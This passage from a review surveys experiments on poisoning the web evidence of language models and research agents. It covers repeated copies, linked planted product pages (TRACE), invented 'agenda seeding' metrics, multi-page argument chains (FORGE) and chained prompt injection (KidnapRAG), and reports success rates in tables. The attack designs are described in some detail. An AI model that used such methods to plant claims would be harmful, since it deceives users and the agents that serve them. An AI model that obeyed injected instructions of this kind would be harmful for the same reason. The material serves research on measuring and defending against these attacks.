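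### How language models respond to repetition

In earlier experiments with conflicting texts, language models preferred passages relevant to the question, passages that matched what they had learned in training, and claims that appeared often. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) summarise this work in *Whose Facts Win?* and test whether a claim's source also matters. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. The models generally preferred claims from government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

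Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government over social media accounts. When two different accounts each supplied a table with the same claim, all 13 models favoured that claim over the government's version, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. When a single account supplied the same table twice, the shift was still 30 points. But when one table named two accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models continued to favour the government. This suggests that the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but in most cases didn't restore their original preference.

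Metales and colleagues tested copied news more directly. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each was true. When given no reports, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share the models accepted after reading reports from invented news outlets.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three rewordings | Three copies, with a note that they have one source |
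|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could do little to raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most discriminating. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with identical copies, which was not a statistically significant change, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. This makes defence harder, because a language model can easily reword a planted claim.

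Gemini 2.5 Pro also overcorrected when given the note. It had accepted a single report 64% of the time, and three copies of that report should be about as convincing as one. With the note, it rejected every claim, including true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story instead of information about the number of sources.

Acceptance also depended on the names of the outlets. When three copies came from one outlet instead of three, Llama 3.2's acceptance fell from 71% to zero and phi4's from 90% to 62%. In contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that models shifted almost as much when one account repeated itself. Their task was different because the models had to choose between two conflicting claims, so it's hard to say how much a second name adds in general. More copies didn't always increase acceptance. With ten copies, it fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for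 phi4, and Metales and colleagues could not explain this by prompt length.

The effects were much smaller for well-known facts. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of false claims about these facts only from 7% to 24%. This fits with planted pages being more effective in data voids, where a model knows little that could contradict them.

Real web documents can produce a similar effect. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 15,058 documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and, for a sample of 200 questions, gave models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63 to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single document did so in 70 to 77%. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents changed the answer more often when it received only one or two, but paraphrases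 overtook them as the number grew.

Paraphrases lost some of their advantage when the model had already seen a document on each side, though only Llama 3.1 70B showed this consistently. An agent that looks for opposing evidence may therefore be harder to sway by repetition. Naphade also removed the web addresses and dates, so the models had fewer clues about whether the documents were independent than a research agent would have.

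Software that splits a text into several records can have a similar effect without changing the wording. Liu, Zhou and Wang gave four small models the same 160 words from one document, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text increased its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Some research agents, such as OmniThink, routinely split pages and might therefore give one planted page the weight of several.

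The results are mixed. A 2026 study by Ross and colleagues, summarised by Liu, Zhou and Wang, found that duplicates and paraphrases did little to help models answer questions about fictional material correctly, while diverse documents helped a lot. Learning a fact from a text is a different task from deciding whether to believe it, so the two findings can both be right. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found signs that most models are sensitive to some forms of dependence between sources. Models in its experiments were more likely to adopt a wrong answer from an outside source if they already found it plausible. This fits Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that models were sceptical of the team's fake cryptocurrency.

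In all of these experiments, the model receives its documents, whereas a research agent can search again or open the original source. Many of the models are also small or date from 2025. The next section describes more realistic tests, in which whole agents encounter fabricated corroboration.

### When repetition is real evidence

Counting any group of similar claims once could protect an agent, but it would also discard information. Suppose ten strangers on a forum each report, from their own experience, that a filter leaks. Each comment might be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the ten people are separate customers, their comments together raise the probability that the filter leaks from 1% to about 37%. People often discover product faults this way before any laboratory tests for them.

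Shao and colleagues measured what is lost by counting each source once. They gave four recent commercial models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. They stated in the prompt how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that the answer was yes. In a second version, they also told the models to use only the earliest report from each source.

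Without that instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every case. With it, they followed the rule precisely and did worse. When all six reports erred independently, their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points because they ignored four of the reports. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones. The instruction therefore made its answers more accurate when the reports were copies, but less accurate when they were independent.

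Strong models, then, can weigh dependent evidence correctly when someone tells them how dependent it is. Given the figures for the dependence, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both matched the exact probability in all 998 cases. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Claude Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. A research agent reading about Tarnwell gets neither figures nor a description, and must estimate the dependence from pages whose author is trying to hide it.

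## Experiments with coordinated false pages

A research agent might be harder to fool than a model that has to answer from three copies of one report, because the agent can search for laboratory results, compare rival filters or leave Tarnwell's pages unopened. Several recent experiments test this by planting false pages where agents can come across them.

### One false page among real results

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with only one planted website per question, which makes it a useful baseline for coordinated attacks. The benchmark has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five problems: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. Each case pairs a harmless question with a false website that a language model wrote. The agent's first search returns five real Google results followed by the false site. Later searches return only real results.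 Another model checks the final answer against a list of warning signs for that case. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the intended harm appears.

The researchers tested 17 models in three kinds of agent. GPT-4.1-mini produced the intended harm in 90.5% of runs when the software searched for the user's exact words and gave the model the results. The rate was 77.8% when the model could choose to search up to three times, and 57.4% in a small deep research system that splits up the question, searches in several rounds and checks for missing information. The choice of model mattered even more. With optional searching, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the harm in 4.6% of runs.

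Misinformation was the most effective attack on average, while prompt injection was among the easier ones to resist. When searching was optional, GPT-5 never obeyed an injected instruction, though the other attacks sometimes worked on it.

Searching more helped agents resist the false page. When Dong and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini search a fixed number of times, raising the number from three to nine cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 37%. When they raised only the maximum number of searches, the rate stayed near 74% because the model tended to stop early. With the number of searches fixed, the simple agent did better than the deep research system, whose advantage had apparently come from searching more. Every extra search brought in real pages, so the false one became a smaller part of the evidence.

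These rates depend on how the researchers chose their cases. They kept a case only if its false page had already misled an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small model. This avoids mistaking an ineffective attack for a robust agent, but it also makes the test harder for the agent. Other choices made the test easier, since the false site appeared only once and the researchers didn't ask for persuasive text. Dong and colleagues present the results as a measure of susceptibility in a simulation and warn against reading them as failure rates for deployed products.

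The survey by Luo and colleagues also covers an unrelated work called SafeSearch, by Zhan and colleagues, which addresses harmful user requests by training search agents to be safe as well as useful.

### A planted result in every search

In Breadcrumbing, an attack that Li and colleagues described in 2026, the attacker appends one controlled result to every search the agent makes. The planted results support each other over the whole run, so an agent that looks for a second opinion gets it from the attacker. According to Luo and colleagues, this succeeds significantly more often than planting a single page.

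Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure an attacker's strength by the number of results planted per round, not the total number of pages. This seems right, and it shows that Breadcrumbing makes a strong assumption, which is that its attacker controls a slot in the search results. Tarnwell, with a few accounts and cheap domains, would need a page that ranks well for every query the agent happens to write.

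### Linked pages around an invented product

Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *EcoGEO*, also gave the attacker a place in every search, and they varied how the planted pages fit together. Their design, TRACE, uses seven pages about an invented product. The entry page looks like a buying guide and links to six supporting pages made to look like an official site, a review, an expert article, a news report, a forum thread and a social media post. The pages appear to the agent as seven sources, but all of them draw on one product description, so they agree about the product's name, features and limitations. The supporting pages also refer to each other.

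The researchers compared TRACE with a single page styled as an official product site. They also compared it with six pages of different kinds, each optimized separately for AI search. These six pages had no entry page, links or cross-references. Agents could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. The table shows how often the final answer recommended the invented product.

| Model and questions | One page | Six unlinked pages | TRACE |
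|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 64 questions from SafeSearch | 35.9% | 39.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.1, 121 e-commerce questions | 56.2% | 61.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SafeSearch | 40.6% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, e-commerce | 52.9% | 58.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, SafeSearch | 39.1% | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, e-commerce | 61.2% | 70.2% | 74.4% |

TRACE did best in all six rows, but its lead over the unlinked pages ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points, and the smallest lead amounts to five questions out of 121. Ye and colleagues report no significance tests or repeated runs. They also tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 questions from a third collection, where a single page led to a recommendation 59.0% of the time and TRACE 73.9%. This is stronger evidence that TRACE beats a single page, but the test had no unlinked set, so it can't separate the effect of coordination from that of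 the number of pages. With GPT-5.1, two methods of rewriting a single page for AI search changed the rate by at most three points, and a third lowered it.

Much of TRACE's advantage seems to come from getting its pages opened. On the 1,000 questions, GPT-5.1 opened a planted page in 58.9% of runs with the single page and 73.8% with TRACE. These totals combine runs in which it did so after the first search with runs in which it did so only later. Both are within 0.1 percentage points of the corresponding recommendation rates. The matching totals may not come from the same runs, and the match is looser for the other two models, but it suggests that GPT-5.1 usually recommended the product once it had opened a page about it, even without further support. A buying guide looks more relevant to a broad shopping question than one manufacturer's site, so the agent is more likely to open it.

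In a separate test of the effect of links, Ye and colleagues made GPT-5.1 open the entry page first. Adding links to that page raised the recommendation rate from 76.6% to 89.1% on the SafeSearch questions and from 70.2% to 93.4% on the e-commerce ones. The agent followed a link in 26 to 30% of those runs, and it searched for the product by name slightly less often.

In a variant of this test with a review as the entry page, the rate on the SafeSearch questions rose from 75.0% to 82.8% with links, although the agent followed none of them. Visible links may make a page look better supported, or the increase may be chance, since the difference is again five questions.

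GPT-5.1 recommended the product more often when there were more supporting pages. On the SafeSearch questions, it did so in 45.3% of answers with an entry page and one supporting page, 50.0% with three supporting pages and 67.2% with six. The e-commerce questions gave a similar pattern (55.4%, 59.5% and 71.9%). The larger sets also contained more kinds of page, so it isn't clear whether six reviews would work as well as one page of each kind.

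Two assumptions make all of these rates higher than an ordinary attacker could expect. The first is that nearly every search returns nine Google results and one planted result, always in fifth place. When Zhang and colleagues' agents had to find the altered page through Google, many runs never reached it. An attacker with a new website would probably do worse. The planted result's position seems less important than being on the list at all. Tenth place worked about as well as fifth, and first place worked worst (50.0% on the SafeSearch questions, compared with 67.2% in fifth place).

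The second assumption is that a search for the product by name returns only planted pages, so the software drops the Google results for these searches. This imitates a data void, but a real search engine would fill the list with loosely related pages and might not have indexed all of the attacker's pages. This assumption affects only the 17 to 36% of TRACE runs in which agents searched for the product by name, while the guaranteed fifth place affects every run.

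Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether such pages could be found on the open web. Like Zhang and colleagues, they considered it unethical to publish false claims to find out.

Extra searches increased the harm in their setup, whereas they had reduced it in the experiment by Dong and colleagues. When the researchers raised the limits from three searches and three opened pages to seven of each, GPT-5.1's recommendation rate rose from 51.6% to 68.8% on the SafeSearch questions and from 55.4% to 76.9% on the e-commerce questions. The later searches returned more of the attacker's pages here, but only honest pages in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Telling an agent to research more thoroughly will therefore help or hurt depending on who has written about the topic. The homeowner's agent might learn a good deal from ten more searches about lead filters in general,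 but very little from ten more about Tarnwell.

### The same claim with better support

In TRACE, the researchers decide when the agent sees a planted page. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves that to the agent's searches and varies how well supported the false claim looks. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, is a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages in eight product categories, including sunscreen, power banks and children's shoes. The researchers invented 154 brands and used a language model to write three sets of 770 false pages each about them. An agent searches the real pages together with one of these sets, so planted pages make up about 1% of the collection. Search results show only a title, an address and a date, so the agent has to open a page to read its text.

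The brand and the false claim stay the same at all three levels. At the first level, the claim is a bare assertion, typically in a personal or community post. At the second, it appears in a plausible guide, ranking, review or news item that also contains some true material. At the third, it comes with apparent corroboration, such as ratings, test reports, certifications and customer feedback.

Descriptions of the third level differ on whether this support lies within one page or across several. In the main text, Bi and colleagues describe a page that adds corroborating signals. In the appendix, they explain that an agent could dismiss all the support in early versions by rejecting one page, so they spread it over several plausible sources that agree without repeating each other's wording. The final version therefore uses corroboration across pages, although a single page can also contain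 several of the signals. Luo and colleagues describe the planted pages as citing each other, but Bi and colleagues describe only pages that agree.

Each brand has five false pages at every level, so HAE-GEO tests whether five pages with varied and credible-looking support work better than five crude ones. It doesn't test whether five false pages work better than one.

Bi and colleagues define three rates. An agent is exposed when a search result or an opened page from the planted set shows it the invented brand. It endorses the brand if the final answer presents it favourably, even as something worth considering. Then

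fooled rate = exposed runs that end in an endorsement / exposed runs

verification rate = exposed runs with a successful check / exposed runs

recovery rate = runs that drop the brand / runs that accepted it and then checked it successfully

A check is successful only if the agent searches for independent evidence about the brand and then opens a relevant, honest page that it hadn't seen before. To count towards the recovery rate, the agent must have treated the brand or its claims favourably before the final answer, then made a successful check and left the brand out of its recommendations.

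Ten models each answered the same 120 questions at every level. Half of the questions asked for a recommendation or comparison, and half asked whether a brand or claim was reliable. The table shows how often the models were fooled with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Bare assertion | Natural context | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
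| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| Unweighted average | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

Better support made the false claim slightly more effective on average. Eight of the ten models were fooled more often at the third level of support than at the first, but the rate rose at both steps for only three. Each percentage is based on roughly 60 exposed runs, so a difference of less than ten points for a single model could easily be chance. The largest rise, 22 points for Claude Opus 4.8, is probably not due to chance.

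The agents' ability to say what was wrong with the evidence fell much further. A separate model, GPT-5.5, scored each run from 0 to 2 on whether the agent had recognised signs of manipulation, such as reviews with a common origin or untraceable certifications. The average fell from 1.02 at the first level to 0.33 at the third. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. Recognition fell by two thirds, yet endorsements rose by only eight points, perhaps because agents often pass over an unfamiliar brand without working out why its evidence is bad. Part of the decline in recognition may also reflect the pages rather than the agents' judgement, since a crude advertisement gives an agent more to criticise.

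The experiment can't show that corroboration alone caused the change. Between the first and third levels, the pages also changed from forum posts to official-looking and editorial formats, which models might trust more even without corroboration. A cleaner test would keep the formats the same and vary only whether the pages supported each other.

Successful checks were very rare, with a verification rate of about 2% at every level under the ordinary prompt. Agents may have tried to check more often than this suggests, because the definition is strict. An agent that searched three times and found only advertising would count as having verified nothing. The brands are also invented, so there may have been little honest material about them to find.

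We can learn almost nothing from the recovery rate with the ordinary prompt, because only two runs per level qualified for it. Even with a prompt that urged caution, only 23 runs qualified across the three levels. No GPT-5.6 Sol runs could qualify, because its records contain no text between the tool calls and the final answer that could show an earlier opinion. The automatic labels are also imperfect. In one of the three example runs in the appendix, the software recorded that an agent had accepted a power bank brand and later recovered, when the agent had been criticising a web page for recommending that brand.

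In this benchmark, Bi and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B endorsed invented brands less often when they could keep searching than when they made one search, received the full text of the top results and had to answer at once. This held even on questions where both versions had encountered an invented brand. However, the agents that could keep searching were not reliably better at recognising the bad evidence. Turning on the models' explicit reasoning both reduced endorsements and improved recognition. It lowered Kimi K3's fooled rate, averaged over the levels, from 47.8% to 38.1%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50.3% to 34.2%.

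Another example run shows how the attack can succeed without a dramatic error. A user asks which of three brands of children's shoes to choose, two of which the researchers invented. The agent finds pages about the invented brands and nothing about the third. It reports that reliable information is available only for those two, and advises choosing between them by the child's age. Preferring documented products is usually sensible, but here it leads the agent to exclude the only real brand.

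In all three examples, the user's question already names an invented brand. The researchers' records list an invented brand for 64 of the 120 questions, close to the number of exposed runs. The fooled rates may therefore mostly reflect cases where the user has already heard of the brand and wants to know more. This situation is realistic, but it differs from TRACE, where the user asks an open question and the agent has to discover the product.

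### Why the success rates can't be ranked

Two of these studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dong and colleagues found that it produced the intended harm in 4.6% of runs, while Ye and colleagues found that it recommended an invented product in 40.6% of answers when they planted just one page. Ye and colleagues took their 64 questions from the benchmark that Dong and colleagues used, so much of the 36-point gap comes from how the two teams set up and scored their tests.

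| Study | Planted material | How the agent meets it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | One site per question | At the end of the first results list | The intended harm appears in the answer |
| Ye and colleagues (TRACE) | Seven linked pages per product | In fifth place in nearly every search | The answer recommends the product |
| Bi and colleagues | Five pages per brand | Through its own searches of a closed collection | The answer presents the brand favourably |
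| Zhang and colleagues | About 13 words on one existing page | Through its own Google searches | The report names the product |

The studies also calculate their rates from different totals. Dong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues count every run, but they guarantee that a planted result appears in the list. Bi and colleagues count only runs in which the agent encountered the brand. Dividing by all 120 runs would lower their third-level figure for Claude Opus 4.8 from 51.6% to about 27%. Zhang and colleagues published both kinds of figure.

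The studies also define success differently. A report that names a product to warn against it would count as a mention for Zhang and colleagues, but not as a recommendation in TRACE. The 4.6% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an average across five harms, including prompt injection, while TRACE covers only shopping. Luo and colleagues surveyed 34 studies and found more than ten incompatible measures of success, and collections ranging from a few pages to over seventy thousand.

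Testing many systems with the same procedure removes some of these problems. SearchGEO, a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, exposes 13 search backends to controlled content among real results and measures how often they endorse it. Its results should therefore be easier to compare across systems than results from separate papers. The study is less informative about coordination because, according to Bi and colleagues, it only partly covers evidence spread over several pages.

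Comparisons within a study are safer because the questions, models and scoring stay the same. Two such comparisons suggest that coordination helps an attacker. The average gain was about 12 points from unlinked pages to TRACE, and about 8 points from bare assertion to apparent corroboration. Neither comparison shows how large the gain would be on the live web.

The amount of honest evidence against the claim may matter more than any of these details. Invented products and brands have an advantage because no honest pages contain evidence against them. Luo and colleagues tested a case where such evidence existed. They planted three pages that called a product the best in its category among honest pages that consistently showed a different product to be better. The agents read planted pages in every run and cited them in nearly all, but the attacker's product was their top choice in none of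 the runs with 18 honest pages on the topic and in 6% of the runs with six.

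## Planted criteria that redirect the research

Those three pages failed because honest pages contradicted them. Tarnwell would have the same problem if independent laboratories had shown that its filter removes little lead. It could instead try to change what the homeowner's agent compares, without disputing those results. For example, it might publish a buying guide that recommends the filters the laboratories favour but adds that reviewers overlook another quality, which Tarnwell has made up. If the agent looks for tests of that quality, it will find only Tarnwell's.

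### How reading shapes the next search

Good research depends on using what early pages say to choose later searches. The homeowner probably can't name the certification standard for lead removal, so her agent has to find the name on an early page and then search for it. The agent can pick up an invented term the same way.

When an agent searches for a term the attacker coined, it finds little besides the attacker's own pages (a data void) and may take a second planted page as confirmation of the first.

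Luo and colleagues surveyed 34 studies and found only nine that involve planning, none of which covers product promotion. To fill this gap, they ran an experiment on an attack they call agenda seeding.

### An experiment with invented metrics

The researchers chose 20 kinds of product, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums, and invented five models of each, so the agents couldn't answer from training. Every model had scores on four ordinary buying criteria. One model led on three of them, which made it the correct recommendation. The attacker's target was the third-best model.

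A language model wrote 18 honest pages for each kind of product, including reviews, comparisons, forum threads, buying guides and news. A second version of the test used only six of the 18, to imitate a topic that few people discuss. The agent started with three queries and received the top four pages for each. It took notes on every source, then wrote two or three follow-up queries. After three rounds of searching, it wrote a short report with a full ranking and a top pick.

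Each attack used three pages on three new domains. In the plain promotion attack, all three pages called the target the best product. The prompt injection attack used the same pages but added a sentence to each, asking AI assistants to put the target first.

In agenda seeding, one of the three pages was a bait page, a buying guide that agreed with the honest reviews but also introduced an invented metric and claimed that most reviewers overlooked it. The guide named the best and second-best products and never mentioned the target. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, claimed that the target was far ahead on that metric.

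The table shows how often the agent's top pick was the target or the best product. Each figure covers 100 runs.

| Planted pages | Target, 18 honest pages | Target, six honest pages | Best product, 18 honest pages | Best product, six honest pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Promotion with injection | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

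Agenda seeding did far better than plain promotion in both versions, and the difference is too large to be chance. It also raised the target to first or second place in 24% of runs with 18 honest pages and 35% of runs with six, while plain promotion did so in at most 8%. The results for prompt injection were not statistically distinguishable from those with no attack.

### One run, step by step

Luo and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared portable power stations with all 18 honest pages available. The best product, Wattix Grid, led on three of the four ordinary criteria, while the target, Ampere Flow, led on none. The invented metric was called the Transient Load Stability Index.

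In the first round, the agent's general queries returned the bait page and the technical explainer along with honest pages. In the second round, the agent searched for the index by name and read the laboratory report. The agent's final report ranked Ampere Flow first.

A careful human buyer might also look up a test that a sensible guide recommends, but the agent's mistake was letting the index outweigh everything else it had read about the two products.

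In 80% of the agenda seeding runs, the agent ran a follow-up search for the invented metric. The metric appeared in 97.5% of the reports, but only 22% made the target their top pick. The attack therefore usually failed at the last step, when the agent decided how much the metric should count.

### Did the extra searches matter?

The agents often found the planted metric pages without any redirection. With 18 honest pages, 40% of runs first reached the planted pages through the general queries of the first round and 53% through follow-up queries. With six honest pages, 82% of runs reached them in the first round.

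Two further tests used only Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 80 runs per condition. With 18 honest pages, limiting the agent to one round of searching cut the runs that recommended the target from ten to five, and the share of reports that mentioned the metric from 95% to 65%. Removing the bait page had a smaller effect, cutting the runs in which the target was the top pick from ten to eight with 18 honest pages and from 22 to 15 with six. These changes in the top pick are small enough to be due to chance.

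Luo and colleagues conclude that the bait page and the extra rounds strengthen the attack, but that its success depends mainly on getting the new criterion into the evidence. This fits their results, but the collection had only 360 honest pages, so a page about power stations was easy to find. On the open web, the technical explainer would compete with thousands of other pages for a general query. The agent might find it only by searching for the metric's name, which would make the bait page much more important.

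### Noticing a criterion and relying on it

The three models differed widely in how often they recommended the target. Qwen3.8-Flash did so in 22.5% of runs with 18 honest pages and 47.5% of runs with six. Kimi-K3 did so in 30% of runs in both versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 2.5% and 7.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the invented metric in every report but gave it little weight in the ranking.

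All three models resisted plain promotion about equally well, so recognising advertising seems to be a different skill from judging whether a criterion matters. But the experiment included no genuine new metric for comparison, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek's model judged the planted one well or would have discounted any unfamiliar criterion. Real advances in product testing may also begin with one guide and one laboratory. An agent that ignored every new criterion with so few sources would be safe from this attack, but it would be slow to learn about, say, a newly discovered contaminant.

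The differences between models also rest on few runs. Kimi-K3's 30% is six runs out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 52%. Qwen3.8-Flash accounts for ten of the 12 additional successes that raised the overall rate from 16% to 28% when honest coverage shrank.

### Why honest pages didn't help more

Two planted pages reported that the target led on an invented metric. Honest pages can outweigh a repeated claim if they address it, but none of them mentioned this metric, so the claim went undisputed whether the agent had six honest pages or 18.

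More honest coverage can make planted pages harder to find and strengthen the case for the best product, but it can't refute a metric that honest reviewers have never heard of. Earlier experiments with invented brands left open whether coordinated pages could succeed against products that already had honest reviews. In this experiment, every product had some honest reviews, and the agent still chose the wrong product in a substantial minority of runs.

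Dividing the work between pages could also make the coordination harder to spot. A program that looked for pages praising the same product might connect the laboratory report with the technical explainer. It would be less likely to connect either with the bait page, which recommends the target's competitors.

### What could change the success rate

The search engine in this experiment used BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An invented name is very rare, so BM25 easily finds the planted pages that contain it. A commercial search engine also uses signals such as a site's reputation, and might not index a new domain at all.

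The honest pages were also artificial. One model wrote them from a table of scores, so they agreed more closely than real reviews would. This probably made plain promotion less effective than it would be where honest reviewers disagree.

Luo and colleagues turned off the models' explicit reasoning. In tests by Bi and colleagues, such reasoning had reduced endorsements of invented brands. The 100 runs also amount to fewer than 100 independent tests, because they cover only 20 kinds of product and the models repeated the same tasks. Luo and colleagues present the results as evidence that agenda seeding is feasible and don't claim to have measured its success rate on real systems. They also tested four defences, which a later section covers.

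### Changing the plan for a whole report

A false claim can also spread through a report that recommends nothing. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 broad questions, such as one about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. For each question, a language model wrote five pages that together supported a false or slanted conclusion. Each page made one step of the argument, and later pages cited the earlier ones as established findings.

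The agent was gpt-researcher, an open-source program that divides a question into subtasks and searches the web for each one. The researchers added the planted pages to the real results for every subtask. A ranking program then kept only the best matches, so a planted page had to outrank real pages to be kept.

Long reports can be partly wrong, so Pan and colleagues measure how much of each report repeats the planted material. They extract 30 claims from the report and calculate

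PRISM = total weight of claims that match planted ones / total weight of all claims

The weights run from 4 for a checkable fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic. A report with 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims therefore has a total weight of 160. If five of the framing claims match planted ones, PRISM is 40/160, or 25%. If five factual claims match instead, it is 12.5%. The researchers chose the weights themselves and didn't test them on readers, but other weightings produced the same general pattern.

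With five planted pages, PRISM averaged 26.4% over the 25 questions and 38.5% on a subset of ten. These figures are shares of a report's weighted claims, so we can't compare them with the share of agenda seeding runs that chose the target.

The ten-question subset gives some evidence that coordination matters. Five varied pages without step-by-step arguments or references to each other scored 20.6%. Adding arguments within each page raised this to 27.9%, and also having the pages refer to each other raised it to 38.5%.

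The most informative test separated the effect of the agent's plan from the effect of the pages it could find. The researchers saved the subtask lists agents wrote with one planted page available and with five, then reused each list with either one or five planted pages in the search results. The table gives the PRISM scores over all 25 questions.

| Source of the plan | One planted page available | Five planted pages available |
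|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted page | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted pages | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the plan from the one-page run, the four extra pages made no difference, presumably because the agent seldom searched for what they contained. With the plan from the five-page run, even one page produced a higher score. Pan and colleagues conclude that the plan causes most of the harm, and they propose a defence that keeps reminding the agent of the original question. Their conclusion is plausible, but a plan written after reading five planted pages may already contain the pages' ideas. The agent could repeat those ideas from the plan without finding further evidence for them.

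PRISM also varied by type of question, at 35.1% for questions about future trends and 14.2% for comparisons of methods. The researchers suggest that explicit comparisons are harder to redirect. Agenda seeding may overcome this by changing the criteria used in the comparison.

Deeper research didn't steadily raise or lower the score, which stayed between 13% and 16% with three planted pages. But the planted material appeared more often as plain factual statements and less often as an obvious point of view, which might make it harder for readers to notice.

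The attack was weaker on two other open-source agents, with average scores of 15.9% on DeerFlow and 7.5% on Perplexica, and results varied greatly between questions. The main result also assumes a large supply of planted text. With five planted pages per question, 52.3% of the documents that gpt-researcher retrieved contained planted material. Pan and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound because the test had no spam filters and did not account for the reputation of websites.

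### Leading the agent away from the question

The same loop can lead an agent away from the user's question altogether. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an early page matches the agent's query but directs it to search for an invented phrase. That search leads to a chain of further pages, each sending the agent to the next, until the last one supplies the attacker's answer. Because these pages contain explicit instructions, this is prompt injection spread over several searches.

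The researchers tested four open-weight models in two agent designs, using multi-step factual questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 23% to 78% of responses, depending on the model and the set of questions. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, the rate on one question set was 51% when the material was spread across separate pages but only 6% when one page contained all of it. The rate rose from 19% with no intermediate pages to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. The main results for this question set use the number of intermediate pages at which the attack worked best against each model, which makes the attack look somewhat stronger.

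The attacker also had advantages that Tarnwell might lack. In the main tests, Choi and colleagues could see the agent's queries in advance and wrote five pages to match each one. When they couldn't see the queries, the rates for the two models they tested ranged from 23% to 38%. The search tool had also indexed every planted page, and hardly any other pages matched the invented phrases.

Newer models may be harder to lead along such a chain, given how well GPT-5 resisted injected instructions in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

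## Campaigns and field tests on the live web

Most experiments so far have kept their false claims off the live web, because real people might read and believe them. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai avoided this problem by inventing things that could hardly hurt anyone. In April 2026, they posted articles about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a nonexistent spacecraft technology, and asked ten AI search tools about it every day. They published the results in October.

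### An invented protocol on real websites

For each tool, the researchers chose the site it cited most often among those where they could post. Some tools had the same top site, which left nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. The researchers posted three articles on each site: one about the protocol, one about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and one about an invented keyboard. The articles contained made-up names and figures so that the researchers could recognise their text in an answer.

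The researchers asked five questions about each topic once a day for a week. Eight of the ten tools cited an article about the protocol. News coverage, such as Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, has focused on the four tools that mainly serve the English-language web: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google AI.

| Tool | Answers counted | Cited an article | Repeated a planted detail |
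|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen, DeepSeek | none | never | never |

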